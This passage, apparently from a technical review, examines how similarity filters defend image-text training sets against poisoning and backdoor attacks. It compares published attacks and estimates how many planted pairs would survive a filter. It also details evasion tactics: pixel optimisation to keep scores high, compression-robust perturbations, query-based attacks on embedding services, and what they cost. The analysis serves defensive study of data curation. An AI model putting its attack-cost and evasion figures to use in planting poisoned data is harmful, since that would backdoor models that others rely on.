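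*HQ-CLIP* (2025) describes changing the data instead of selecting pairs, using a vision-language model to enrich the captions in a set of 150 million pairs. A CLIP model trained on this set slightly outperformed one trained on the 2 billion pairs that Fang and colleagues selected, scoring 52.5% against 51.9% on one retrieval test and 77.9% against 77.3% on another. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that a trained quality classifier also improved retrieval. The same paper reports that 22.3% of the image addresses in DataComp's 128-million pool no longer worked by June 2024, so the supply of dead links that an attacker might take over is growing.

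AI agents can now search for filtering rules themselves. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent ten attempts to select data from DataComp's smallest pool and showed it benchmark results after each one. Its selection clearly beat keeping the top 30% of pairs by CLIP score, the strongest filter in the comparison. An agent told only to optimise benchmark scores has no reason to look for planted pairs.

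*SkillRater* (2026) still lists the plain score among the heuristics that dominate large-scale curation, and *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) found it "a very strong baseline" that its own method did not beat.

### The case against filtering

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto raised a more basic challenge to filtering in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (May 2026). They argue that a language model trained with enough computing power does best on unfiltered text. To test this, they trained models of different sizes on 670 million tokens (word pieces) of raw web text and on five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. Some runs made many passes over the data. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered text.

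Raw text needs a lot of computation to gain this advantage. When the researchers enlarged the pool to 10 billion tokens, the training needed for raw text to outperform filtered text grew faster than the pool. Extrapolating to a 240-trillion-token web archive, they predict that raw text would overtake text selected by one standard filter at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs at the time.

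Mohri and colleagues also deliberately added junk data. Random strings did little harm to large models. Documents with their words in shuffled order even helped, probably because a model can still learn from them which words occur together. But this advantage disappeared on the first word of a document, where nothing yet marks the text as shuffled or intact. They expect real damage from data that look normal but are wrong, such as "The capital of France is Copenhagen" repeated often enough that a model learns it as fact.

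A mismatched caption is more like this exception than like a random string. Nothing in a photograph of a dog indicates that its caption will be about a hotel, so the model cannot easily identify the pair as junk. This is a reason to expect image-text training to tolerate noise less well than language modelling.

Even so, part of the lesson carries over. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, used the 128-million-pair pool and varied the length of training. After 128 million pairs seen, a filter like LAION's was 7.5 points ahead of no filter, averaged over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million, no filter was better. By then the model had seen each of the filtered pairs about 35 times. Goyal and colleagues model the error after n pairs as

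error = a·nᵇ + d

where b is negative, so that the error falls towards d as training goes on. The further b is below zero, the more useful the data. They assume that usefulness decays with repetition, so that b on the (k + 1)-th viewing is

b · (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is a half-life. If τ were 10, a pair would have a quarter of its original b after 20 repetitions. At some point a fresh pair of poor quality teaches the model more than a good pair it has seen many times. The best share to keep therefore grows with computing power. The top 10% to 20% was best for short training runs, and the top 40% was the best of the shares they compared for long ones.

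Nicolicioiu and colleagues found the same in 2026. In runs about eight times longer than DataComp prescribes, a model trained only on the top 30% averaged 17.3%, and one trained on the whole pool averaged 19.0%. Adding a second copy of the top 30% to the whole pool raised the average to 19.6%. These averages vary by about a point between runs, but on ImageNet the order was the same and the differences were clearer (7.3%, 9.0% and 9.8%).

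Both experiments used small pools, and Goyal and colleagues caution that the reversal could come much later for larger ones. Contrastive training compares pairs with one another, so a pool ten times the size offers a hundred times as many comparisons. Filtering still helped in DataComp's largest test, but the advantage of keeping the top 30% over using no filter shrank from 11.9 points at 1.28 billion pairs to 4.1 at 12.8 billion. The evidence supports looser filters and mixtures for curators with plenty of computing power, but nobody has yet shown at full scale that using no filter is best for image-text data.

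Mixing the whole pool back in would weaken any protection a filter gives. Nicolicioiu and colleagues' mixture keeps every pair, giving weight 2 to those in the top 30% and weight 1 to the rest, for an average weight of 1.3. A planted pair that fails the filter therefore appears in training only 23% less often than it would without a filter (1/1.3 ≈ 0.77), and one that passes appears 54% more often (2/1.3 ≈ 1.54).

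Mohri and colleagues offer a simple theory of why large models tolerate junk, and it is less reassuring where backdoors are concerned. Suppose the training data contain several tasks whose inputs do not overlap, and a linear model with room for r independent patterns has to learn them all. The smallest achievable error is

noise + Σ_{j>r} σ_j²

where σ_j measures the strength of the j-th strongest pattern. The sum covers the patterns that do not fit. Once r is large enough, it is empty, and junk no longer interferes with anything useful because the model stores it separately. The same spare capacity can hold a backdoor, as in Manoj and Blum's analysis, since only images with the trigger belong to that task.

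### What a benchmark average leaves out

Curators choose between filters by benchmark accuracy, which would be nearly the same whether a filter removed every planted pair or none. If an attack makes the model misread one of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's usual test set, ImageNet accuracy falls by 0.002 points and the average over 38 tasks falls by about 0.00005. In Nicolicioiu and colleagues' longer runs, chance alone changed that average by about one point from run to run.

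An average can hide much larger effects of filtering. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, collected 100 billion pairs and used CLIP to select 5 billion with English captions. Compared with a random English sample of the same size, the selection improved results on familiar benchmarks such as ImageNet but worsened them on tests with household objects and landmarks from around the world. The filter had removed a disproportionate share of pairs from less represented cultures.

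Such losses could help an attacker who targets a rare subject. Suppose a dataset has 100 planted pairs and 150 clean ones on that subject. If the filter keeps all the planted pairs but only 30 of the clean ones, because CLIP scores this subject poorly, the attacker's share of the subject's pairs rises from 40% to 77%.

### What strict selection costs an attacker

Discarding 70% to 85% of a pool is still a real obstacle. Suppose an attacker needs 300 planted pairs to survive, the number that gave Carlini and Terzis' backdoor a success rate of about 50%. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread for clean and planted pairs, the attacker has to plant roughly this many:

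| Average planted score compared with clean pairs | Filter keeps 30% | Filter keeps 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations lower | 52,000 | 250,000 |
| 1 standard deviation lower | 4,700 | 14,400 |
| Equal | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 standard deviation higher | 440 | 620 |

If the planted pairs are badly mismatched, the stricter filter forces an attacker to plant almost five times as many, and a quarter of a million planted pairs would be hard to hide in a small pool. The attacker needs only twice as many if the pairs score as well as clean ones. Planting 2,000 pairs instead of 1,000 adds little expense, since $60 would once have bought control of 40,000 images in LAION-400M.

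Filtering also gives each surviving pair more influence, because the same amount of training covers fewer pairs. If one in ten thousand pairs in DataComp's 128-million-pair pool is planted, there are 12,800 planted pairs, and without a filter the model trains on each of them once. If the filter keeps 15% of planted and clean pairs alike, 1,920 planted pairs remain, but the model trains on each about 6.7 times, so the total is still 12,800 exposures. If every planted pair passes while the filter still keeps 15% of the pool, the total rises to about 85,000. With Shechter and Carmon's sampling method, a single pair can appear up to 56 times.

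An attacker often knows which model will score the data. Fang and colleagues note that curators used OpenAI's CLIP to build most large public image-text datasets, including LAION-5B and DataComp's best dataset. A planted pair that passes one of these filters by a wide margin therefore has a good chance of passing the others.

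## Similarity filters tested against known attacks

Some researchers, unlike the builders of large datasets, have tested a similarity filter by first planting poisoned pairs in the data. The filter caught nearly all the planted pairs in the simplest attacks and almost none in several others.

### Sheep and aeroplanes

Filtering worked very well against the attack by Yang and colleagues, which paired photographs of aeroplanes with captions about sheep. They fine-tuned a trained CLIP model on about 161,000 pairs, of which 125 (0.08%) were planted. After the attack, they searched 500 other photographs using captions about sheep, and the first aeroplane in the results had an average rank of 2.2.

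The filter scored every pair with a different version of CLIP from the one under attack. Genuine pairs centred on a cosine distance of 0.75 and planted ones on 0.85, so the filter removed every pair above 0.80. A model trained on the remaining pairs ranked its first aeroplane 49.6th on average, close to the 47.9 of the original CLIP model before further training. Filtering had little effect on ordinary searches. The right photograph appeared among the first ten results for 97.0% of captions, compared with 97.1% for a model trained on clean data.

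Yang and colleagues do not report the filter's recall, but another of their experiments allows a rough estimate. With a poison fraction of only 0.03%, the first aeroplane ranked about sixth, so the filter must have removed well over half of the planted pairs. Yang and colleagues credit its success to the mismatch between image and text.

They knew which pairs were planted, so they could place the cutoff midway between the two groups. They suggest that a curator who doesn't know this check a random sample by hand and use it to set the cutoff. But a sample of 1,000 pairs would contain fewer than one planted pair on average, so the curator would see only where the genuine pairs lie. Common cutoffs for web data are stricter. LAION-2B's corresponds to a distance of 0.72, which would easily remove typical planted pairs, but it would also remove most genuine ones.

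### Nineteen attacks on one filter

In September 2026, Li and colleagues published a much broader comparison. They planted 19 known attacks in separate datasets and filtered each dataset with the plain similarity score, which they call CLIPScore. CLIPScore was the baseline for their own defence, TraceGuard, which compares pairs with one another. Some of the attacks target CLIP itself, and others target models that answer questions about images or caption them.

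*ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attacks CLIP by attaching carefully chosen captions about one thing to a picture of another. *C² ATTACK* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which also targets CLIP, leaves the images unchanged and relabels those that strongly show a chosen concept, so that the concept itself becomes the trigger.

On average, the similarity filter removed 36.5% of the planted pairs and 4.6% of the clean ones. But it removed more than 93% of the planted pairs in six attacks and less than 27% in the other 13. The table omits one attack, CorruptEncoder, which succeeded only 0.02% of the time even without a filter.

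| Kind of planted pair | Attack | Recall | Poison fraction (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched | Targeted poisoning | 100% | 0.2% |
| Mismatched | Yang and colleagues' attack | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Mismatched | Patch backdoor | 97.4% | 0.5% |
| Mismatched | ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 1% |
| Mismatched | BadSem | 13.2% | 5% |
| Mismatched | TokenSwap | 6.3% | 50% |
| Mismatched | C² Attack | 1.1% | 1% |
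| Plausible | BadCLIP | 97.7% | 1.5% |
| Plausible | BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 0.3% |
| Plausible | Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.1% | 5% |
| Plausible | Concept-Guided Backdoor | 7.9% | 5% |
| Plausible | CBV | 7.6% | 5% |
| Plausible | Shadowcast | 0% | 3% |
| Plausible | MP-Nav | 0% | 0.6% |
| Image with attacker's chosen response | VL-Trojan | 96.6% | 0.5% |
| Image with attacker's chosen response | TrojVLM | 6.6% | 50% |
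| Image with attacker's chosen response | BadMLLM | 6.5% | 30% |
| Poisoned image with a class name | PoisonedEncoder | 18.2% | 9% |

Li and colleagues kept the poison fractions of the original papers. They give no table of these, but their results allow rough estimates. The filter seems to have removed the lowest-scoring 5% of each dataset, which would mean that

0.05 = ε × recall + (1 − ε) × false positive rate

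For the patch backdoor, a recall of 97.4% and a false positive rate of 4.55% give an ε of about 0.5%. The formula is unreliable when recall and false positive rate are nearly equal, so some estimates use TraceGuard's removal figures instead. The C² Attack figure is the one its designers used.

The smallest fraction used in these attacks, 0.2%, is 20 times one pair in ten thousand. This gap matters less for a filter with a fixed cutoff, because it scores each pair separately and should detect a mismatched pair equally well whether there are ten others like it or a thousand.

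The large planted fractions do distort the recall of a filter that removes only 5% of the data. If half of a dataset is planted, such a filter can remove at most 10% of the planted pairs, however good its scores are. The 6.6% recall on TrojVLM is therefore not as poor as it looks. The filter removed only 3.5% of the clean pairs, so it was almost twice as likely to remove a planted pair as a clean one. The highest possible recall was also 10% on TokenSwap, and about 17% on BadMLLM.

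### Where mismatch explains the results

The four attacks at the top of the table support the simple explanation. Each pairs an image with a caption about something else, and the filter removed at least 93% of the planted pairs. For the targeted attack, it removed all of them and the attack stopped working. Attacks whose captions plausibly match their images mostly got past the filter. *Shadowcast*, which hides its change in the pixels and keeps the caption accurate, needed only 50 planted pairs among 3,500 clean ones in its original tests. In Li and colleagues' version, it succeeded 97% of the time, and filtering lowered that by 0.2 percentage points.

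A recall of zero is stronger evidence that the filter fails against Shadowcast than against MP-Nav. Randomly removing 5% of the data would have caught about five of Shadowcast's roughly 100 planted pairs, so catching none is worse than chance. MP-Nav had only about 20 planted pairs, and random removal would have missed all of them about a third of the time.

Some mismatched attacks don't fit the explanation. BadSem and TokenSwap change what a caption says about the objects in an image or how they relate. A caption that names the right objects but confuses their roles still largely matches the image, so it can score well. The filter needs a large mismatch to work, so it can miss an attacker who only wants to teach a model a wrong detail.

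C² Attack is harder to explain. The filter removed 1.1% of its relabelled images and 5.1% of the clean ones, so the relabelled images were less likely to have very low scores. This may be because some of the new labels were correct. In several of Hu and colleagues' tests, the attacker's label is "airplane" and the trigger concept is also "airplane", or a related one such as "engine". But correct labels cannot fully explain the result in the 19-attack comparison, because the attack's success rate fell by 93 percentage points when TraceGuard removed nearly all the planted pairs, and a model would recognise real aeroplanes without those pairs.

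BadCLIP is an exception in the other direction, though the evidence conflicts. It links an optimised visual trigger to a target text while keeping the captions natural, and Li and colleagues include it among attacks whose pairs look plausible. In their main comparison, the similarity filter caught 97.7% of its pairs. In a separate experiment comparing how well different measures distinguish planted from clean pairs, the similarity score caught only 2% at a cutoff that removed 5% of the clean pairs. They do not explain the difference. The filter lowered BadCLIP's success rate after training by almost 70 percentage points, about as much as TraceGuard did, which supports the higher figure. For the other four attacks in the separate experiment, the results roughly match those in the main comparison.

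### What a stricter cutoff could change

Li and colleagues' filter removed only about 5% of the clean data, whereas the filters curators use on web pools discard 70% or more of all pairs. A low recall in their comparison therefore does not show that the same attack would get past a production filter.

If clean and planted scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, the distance between the distributions can be calculated from the measured recall, and the recall at any other cutoff follows from that distance. The table gives the recall calculated this way for a filter that removes 70% of the clean pairs.

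| Attack | Measured recall | Estimated recall at the stricter cutoff | Planted pairs left out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 99.99% | 0 |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 94% | 18 |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.1% | 80% | 59 |
| C² Attack | 1.1% | 45% | 166 |

Removing 70% of the pairs at random would leave 90. The stricter filter would cut BadCLIP++'s share of the data to about a fifth of what it was. But it would nearly double C² Attack's share, because the planted pairs would survive more often than the clean ones.

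The same calculation is impossible for Shadowcast, since the filter caught none of its pairs. In Li and colleagues' separate experiment, Shadowcast's median planted pair scored clearly below the median clean pair, although very few planted pairs were among the lowest-scoring. A filter that removes 70% of the clean data would therefore remove more than half of Shadowcast's pairs, which could still be no better than removing pairs at random. For MP-Nav, the two medians were almost the same, so a stricter cutoff would probably remove planted and clean pairs at similar rates.

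These estimates are optimistic about how many mismatched pairs the filter would catch, because they assume a normal distribution, which has very thin tails. Real scores include odd cases, such as the hotel living room that CLIP matched with a headline about a town in New Zealand. If 1% of 40,000 planted pairs in LAION-400M scored high enough to pass by chance, 400 would get through, more than the 300 that Carlini and Terzis used for a backdoor.

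Li and colleagues also worked mostly with datasets that had already been cleaned or captioned by hand, such as Conceptual Captions and COCO, so a mismatched pair stood out. In a raw web pool, many ordinary pairs are also mismatched, so removing the worst 5% would mostly remove accidental mismatches and could leave many planted ones. Part of the 70% that production filters discard is therefore needed just to make the pool as clean as the datasets in these tests.

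### High recall and a working attack

ToxicTextCLIP shows that a high recall can mean little. An attacker who wants a model to misclassify a photograph as a zebra could copy captions from real pictures of zebras, but those often mention irrelevant details, such as people watching from a tent, which Yao and colleagues found weaken the attack. They therefore prefer captions whose background suits the class in general, such as grassland for zebras. For more than half of the ImageNet classes, a collection of a million pairs contained fewer than 30 suitable captions, so they use a text generator to produce more.

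Yao and colleagues tested the attack on 24 random photographs, each with a random wrong label and 35 captions, for a total of 840 planted pairs in a million (0.084%). The model gave 23 of the 24 photographs the intended wrong label, compared with 15 for Yang and colleagues' method. The generated captions were also more fluent than the original web captions by a standard measure, so a filter for badly written text would be unlikely to reject them. Three defences designed for CLIP reduced the success rate only to between 64% and 75%. Yao and colleagues did not test a plain similarity filter.

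When Li and colleagues tested the filter on this attack, it removed 93.7% of the planted pairs, probably because the attack fits each caption to the false label and never to the picture. The captions are inconspicuous only when read without the images. If a photograph of a refrigerator has a caption about zebras on grassland, a better description of the zebras brings the caption no closer to the photograph, and may well move it further away.

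Even so, filtering lowered the attack's success rate by only 46 percentage points, to roughly 50%. About 1,000 of the 100,000 pairs in Li and colleagues' dataset were planted, so some 60 planted pairs survived the filter. TraceGuard's recall was slightly lower, at 91.3%, so it missed 80 or 90 planted pairs, and the attack worked as well as it had without any defence.

To find out whether the surviving pairs were responsible, Li and colleagues trained further models on different parts of the same dataset:

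| Pairs removed before training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| Only the planted pairs that TraceGuard detected | 79.0% |
| All planted pairs | 1.6% |
| Only clean pairs, chosen at random | 94.4% |

Each figure comes from a single training run. The unfiltered attack succeeded 93% of the time in the main comparison and 81% here, so differences of about ten points between runs mean little, but the fall to 1.6% is far larger. Removing more than nine tenths of the planted pairs had no clear effect, and removing the rest stopped the attack.

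If the planted pairs were spread over 24 photographs, as in the original attack, three or four captions per photograph would have survived. Carlini and Terzis needed only three pairs for a 40% success rate in a dataset 30 times as large. The surviving captions must have been spread fairly evenly, since the attack would otherwise have failed on most of the photographs. An attacker who plants 35 captions for a photograph when a few would be enough can lose most of them to filtering and still succeed.

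Low recall can also be misleading. PoisonedEncoder, an attack that Li and colleagues adapted from image-only models, succeeded 100% of the time without a filter. The similarity filter removed just 18% of the attack's planted pairs, yet the success rate fell to zero and ordinary accuracy dropped by less than one point. When Li and colleagues removed the same share of the dataset using one of TraceGuard's rankings, the attack still succeeded every time. Some planted pairs evidently matter much more than others, so a curator who knows only how many the filter removed cannot tell whether the important ones are gone.

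## Attacks designed to keep similarity scores high

A similarity filter removes nearly all of the pairs planted by the simplest attacks because those pairs are not designed to pass it. An attacker who knows about the filter can choose to plant only pairs that score well. The harm those pairs can still do depends on how they get their high scores.

### The filter as a constraint

Koh and colleagues treat evasion as an optimisation problem. An attacker who faces no filter looks for the planted points that do the most damage. An attacker who faces a known filter looks for the most damaging points among those that it keeps:

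maximise the error of the model trained on D and P, subject to |P| = ε|D| and P ⊆ F

Here D is the clean data, P is the set of planted points and F is the set of all points that would pass the filter. For a similarity filter, F contains every pair that scores above the cutoff.

The experiments tested five filters protecting linear classifiers, each of which removed the most anomalous 5% of each class. Two measured how far a point lay from its class average. The other three checked its distance from its nearest neighbours, how well the data's main directions of variation described it, and how well a model trained on the whole dataset fitted it. Besides damaging the spam detector, the attacks raised a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 29% with 3% planted data.

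The two filters based on averages failed because 3% of planted data hardly moves an average, so the permitted region stays almost fixed and the attacker can search inside it. Placing the planted points close together gets them past the other three filters, and in this setting it doesn't weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that if many different planted points can produce a classifier, then the same number of copies of two points, one from each class, can produce it too. Deleting duplicates would not help much, because the copies can differ slightly.

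Attacks do less damage when they don't account for the filter. Against a filter based on training loss, one such attack raised the spam error to only 10%. An improved version, which also required the planted points to have a low loss, raised it to about 24%.

These error rates are weak evidence about CLIP. The attacker controlled 300 times the share considered here and wanted to raise the average error, which requires changing the whole classifier. Koh and colleagues note that targeted attacks need much less poisoned data, and cite one that caused a single chosen error with about 50 planted examples. Their attacker also knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure, and could work out how each planted point would affect a linear model, a calculation nobody can do exactly for CLIP.

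An attacker can also treat a similarity filter as a constraint. If the scoring model is public, this constraint is easier to satisfy than any of the five, because the attacker can check each pair separately.

Of the five filters, the one based on training loss is the closest to a scoring model trained on the pool itself, and it was the hardest to evade without exact knowledge of the defender's training setup. It greatly reduced the damage when the defender stopped training after one pass through the data or used a different loss function, while the attacks still worked against the other four filters. Evading a learned filter therefore seems to require a good guess at the model it uses.

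### When the filter and the trained model read different features

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) ran a crude attack and an optimised one against the same similarity filter. Both attacks aim to make a text-to-image model draw, say, a cat when a user asks for a dog. The crude attack plants pictures of cats with captions about dogs. The optimised attack, Nightshade, changes the pixels in pictures of dogs too slightly for a person to notice, then plants the pictures with captions about dogs. The change moves each picture's features, as an image generator computes them, towards those of a cat.

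With a cutoff that removed 10% of the clean pairs, the filter caught 89% of the crude pairs but only 47% of the optimised ones. Shan and colleagues planted 300 pairs for each concept, so about 160 optimised pairs remained, and about 100 are enough for the attack. Removing the detected pairs lowered the attack's success rate by less than four percentage points.

The clean pairs here came from LAION, so they had already passed a similarity filter. A filter that removes another 10% of them is therefore stricter than it seems beside filters that discard 70% or more of a web pool. If the two scoring models are alike, its cutoff must be higher than LAION's, and LAION's filter would have caught less than 47% of the optimised pairs. Assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread, a curator would have to discard about half of LAION to catch 89% of the optimised pairs.

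Shan and colleagues suggest that the filter does badly because the scoring model and the generator rely on different features. A scoring model learns to match pictures with text, so it probably relies mostly on what a picture shows. A generator's image encoder learns to reconstruct pictures, so it may depend more on fine detail, which is where the hidden change lies.

Two other results fit this explanation. Pairs optimised with one generator worked 72% to 90% of the time against three others, so the change carries over well between models of the same kind. Replacing every caption in the training data with one written by a captioning model lowered the success rate by less than six points. The captioning model labels the picture a dog, as a person would, so the new captions often still name the concept under attack.

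However, the hidden change also has some effect on the scoring model. If it had none, the filter would have caught about 10% of the planted pairs, as it did with clean pairs. Shan and colleagues think a curator could build a scoring model more sensitive to such changes, but they left this to future work. Shadowcast relies on the same kind of hidden change, and a similarity filter caught none of its pairs in the comparison of 19 attacks.

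Enough Nightshade attacks together can damage a model in general. When Shan and colleagues attacked 250 concepts with 100 images each, the generator's pictures became noticeably worse even for unrelated requests. If these 25,000 images had been mismatched at random instead of coordinated, they would have been lost in the noise of a web pool. However, the generator was an existing model that received further training, which is easier to disturb than one trained from scratch. A generator they trained from scratch needed attacks on 500 concepts for similar damage.

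### Detectors for known perturbations

Shan and colleagues released Nightshade so that artists could discourage companies from training on their work without permission, which means anyone can also use it to produce examples for training a detector. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) did this for Nightshade and other tools, including Glaze, which protects an artist's style. The detector recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. At that rate, if someone used Nightshade to alter 40,000 images, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, the detector would miss about eight.

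LightShed uses a neural network that suppresses a picture's content and reconstructs only the pattern added to it. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, examined why this works. They found that the added patterns are regular and follow the structure of the picture instead of spreading out like random noise, which makes them easier to learn. Applying Glaze on top of Nightshade made the alteration more detectable. They analyzed the detector on only nine pictures in four versions each, so their results are better evidence of how detection works than of how often it succeeds.

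The near-perfect figure applies to a tool the detector was trained on. LightShed's developers say on its website that it identifies "known poisoning techniques". A single trained detector recognised several tools, but if an attacker keeps a new method private, the curator has no examples of it to train on.

Redrawing every image avoids this problem because it requires no examples of the attack. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can defeat the protective perturbations that some artists rely on. Detection alone harms artists less, as Shan and colleagues point out, because a curator who discards a Nightshade image has stopped training on that artist's work.

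### Pairs that really match

*Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that blends a logo into each picture, on a backpack for example, and leaves the caption unchanged. The caption still describes the picture correctly, so nothing is wrong with any single image-caption pair. An image generator trained on many pictures with the same logo starts adding it to its own pictures, even when the user has not asked for a logo.

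Inserting the logos changed the similarity between picture and caption by only 0.008 on average. A change that small matters only for pairs already very close to the cutoff, and Jang and colleagues note that an attacker can start with pairs that score well. People shown a mix of altered and original pictures rarely noticed the logos. OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected the altered pictures about as often as it wrongly rejected the originals.

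But the attack needs a very large share of the training data. The table shows how often the logo appeared in generated pictures for one of the two datasets tested.

| Share of training pictures with the logo | Any request | Requests that mention a backpack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | not tested | 8.5% |
| 5% | not tested | 48.5% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | not tested |
| 100% | 45.0% | not tested |

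For the last column, Jang and colleagues put the logo only on pictures of backpacks. Even the 1% in the top row is 100 times the share considered here, so the experiment is not evidence that the attack would work on a web-scale pool. They consider a different victim, someone who downloads a small dataset from a sharing site to adapt an existing model, and the attacker may have prepared every picture in it.

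No cutoff on individual similarity scores could stop this attack, because the scores are accurate. Jang and colleagues conclude that a defence has to examine pictures as a set. GPT-4o could find the repeated logo when they showed it several pictures at once, but they considered this too expensive for routine use.

### Images that score highly with unrelated text

An attacker can also keep a false caption and change the picture until the scoring model gives the two a high similarity score. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) measured how far such changes can raise the score in ImageBind, a model derived from CLIP that also handles sound and other kinds of data. The study limited how much each of the picture's colour values, which run from 0 to 255, could change.

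| Picture and text | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Genuine match | 0.29 |
| Unrelated text, picture unaltered | 0.09 |
| Unrelated text, values changed by at most 1 | 0.57 |
| Unrelated text, values changed by at most 4 | 0.87 |
| Unrelated text, values changed by at most 16 | 0.96 |

Changing a picture by a single step, which nobody would see, made a false pair score about twice as high as a genuine one. Scores can rise this far because even genuine pictures are not very close to their text, which leaves room for an altered picture to be closer.

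An attacker can avoid suspiciously high scores by stopping at an ordinary one. Rejecting unusually high scores could catch a pair that scores 0.96, since genuine scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, but it would miss a pair with an ordinary score. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues stopped altering each picture once ImageBind misclassified it. The average similarity was then 0.26, slightly below that of genuine pairs, and 98% of the pictures received the false label.

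### Unknown and combined scoring models

All the scores in the table come from attacks on a model whose inner workings the attacker could inspect. To test attacks without this access, Zhang and colleagues altered pictures using one model and tried them on others. They counted how often the other models gave a picture the attacker's label, which is related to passing a similarity filter but not the same.

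Pictures altered for one model fooled another with the same type of image encoder 88% to 100% of the time, but fooled a model with a different type at most 1% of the time. Requiring a pair to pass several public scoring models of different types still gives little protection, because the attacker can alter each picture for all of them at once. When Zhang and colleagues did this for two such models, the pictures fooled both models and ImageBind every time, and a fourth model, AudioCLIP, 90% of the time.

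The 90% figure applies only to a partly trained version of AudioCLIP that was still close to the CLIP model it came from. The altered pictures did not work against the final version, apparently because further training on other data had changed the model too much. This is encouraging for curators who train their own scoring model.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked Amazon's commercial embedding service Titan, a model they knew nothing about. Only 3% of the pictures they had altered to fool public models also fooled Titan. When they could also submit pictures to Titan and see the resulting embeddings, the success rate rose to 42%, after an average of about 18,000 queries per picture. If a curator keeps the scoring model private and lets no outsider query it, the attacker's success rate would be roughly 3%. The attacker would then have to plant about 10,000 pairs to get 300 through.

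Many curators give up the advantage of a private filtering model by using one of OpenAI's published models. Even a private model doesn't help against Nightshade or Silent Branding, whose image-caption pairs score well because the captions fit the images.

### Recompressing or rebuilding the picture

The hidden changes are fragile unless the attacker designs them to survive image processing. Saving an altered picture as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, reduced the attack's success on ImageBind from 100% to 5%. Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, tested other simple operations on the same kind of altered pictures. Before these operations, the average similarity to the attacker's text was 0.72. Blurring reduced it to 0.10, a random combination of geometric changes such as shifting and rescaling reduced it to 0.12, and mirroring the picture reduced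 it to 0.20. All three reduced scores would fail the usual cutoffs.

Zhang and colleagues then accounted for JPEG compression when altering the pictures. This raised the success rate after compression to 88%, with an average similarity of 0.40, still above that of a genuine pair. It also lowered similarity without compression from 0.77 to 0.36, but a filter with a cutoff of 0.3 would still pass a typical picture, compressed or not.

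The same pictures also weakened a consistency check, which compares a picture's embedding with that of a slightly modified copy. For ordinary pictures, the average similarity was 0.88 across six kinds of modification. The original altered pictures averaged only 0.37, so a curator could easily have spotted them. Preparing pictures for JPEG also gave them some resistance to the other modifications, so they averaged 0.78 and their values overlapped with those of ordinary pictures.

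Akbarian and colleagues defend against these attacks with a generative model that compresses the picture into a short description and then reconstructs it, which removes most changes that do not look like natural image content. This reduced an altered picture's similarity to the attacker's text from 0.72 to 0.12, while an unaltered picture's embedding hardly changed. They also tested an attacker who knows the generative model and takes it into account. Most of these attacks were still below a similarity of 0.19 after 3,000 optimisation steps, whereas attacks on the undefended model generally reached 0.8 in fewer than 1,000.

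This is the best result against a prepared attacker among these experiments, but it covers only one attack method on one model. Akbarian and colleagues acknowledge that MagNet, an earlier defence that also rebuilt pictures, failed against attackers who knew how it worked. They explain their result by saying that rebuilding disrupts the signal that guides the attacker's search, but a different search might not need that signal.

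Computing time is another obstacle. Rebuilding a picture took about 0.3 seconds, so rebuilding all 12.8 billion in DataComp would take about a million hours. A curator could avoid most of this by rebuilding only the pictures that have already passed the ordinary filter.

A curator who rebuilds a picture only to score it would catch a false caption but not a Nightshade image, whose caption is accurate. To defend against Nightshade, the curator would also have to train on the rebuilt picture.

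### What evasion costs

Nightshade shows that an attack can keep similarity scores high without becoming weaker. The crude version needed 500 to 1,000 images, whereas the version that passed the filter more easily needed about 100. Ordinary pictures of cats differ in pose, background and style, and these differences partly cancel out during training. Shan and colleagues optimised their images to push the model in one consistent direction, so each had more influence. This optimisation takes computing time and requires access to an open model similar to the one under attack.

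Silent Branding's poisoned pairs, by contrast, pass the filter almost unchanged, but each has so little effect on the model that the attacker needs to poison a large share of the dataset.

Pairing a false caption with an altered picture costs little. Zhang and colleagues spent about $1.08 per picture on queries to Amazon's service. At a success rate of 42%, 300 successful pictures would take about 710 attempts and cost roughly $770. This assumes that the attacker can query the curator's scoring model. If the attacker can download the model, there are no query fees.

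It is unclear whether these pairs would still poison a model, because Zhang and colleagues studied models that were already trained and did not train any on the altered pictures. Suppose an attacker wants a model to mistake a particular refrigerator for a zebra, and alters its photograph until the scoring model rates it as a good match for a caption about zebras. A model trained on the pair could learn to associate the refrigerator with zebras. Or it could associate the hidden pattern with zebras, in which case the attack would have no effect on an unaltered photograph of the refrigerator.

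The second outcome seems more likely if the new model processes images much as the scoring model does, since the pattern alone would then account for the caption. If the two models differ, the pattern may have no effect on the new one, leaving only the refrigerator to learn from. Making the pairs score high could therefore weaken the attack considerably or not at all. Testing this would require planting such pairs, filtering the pool and training a model on what remains.

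## Defences that look beyond the single pair

Most attacks need several planted pairs that work together. A similarity filter scores each pair separately, but a curator who compares the pairs may find traces of this coordination.

Li and colleagues built TraceGuard on this idea. Every training pair pushes the model's parameters in some direction. For one layer of the model, the extent to which pairs i and j push the same way is

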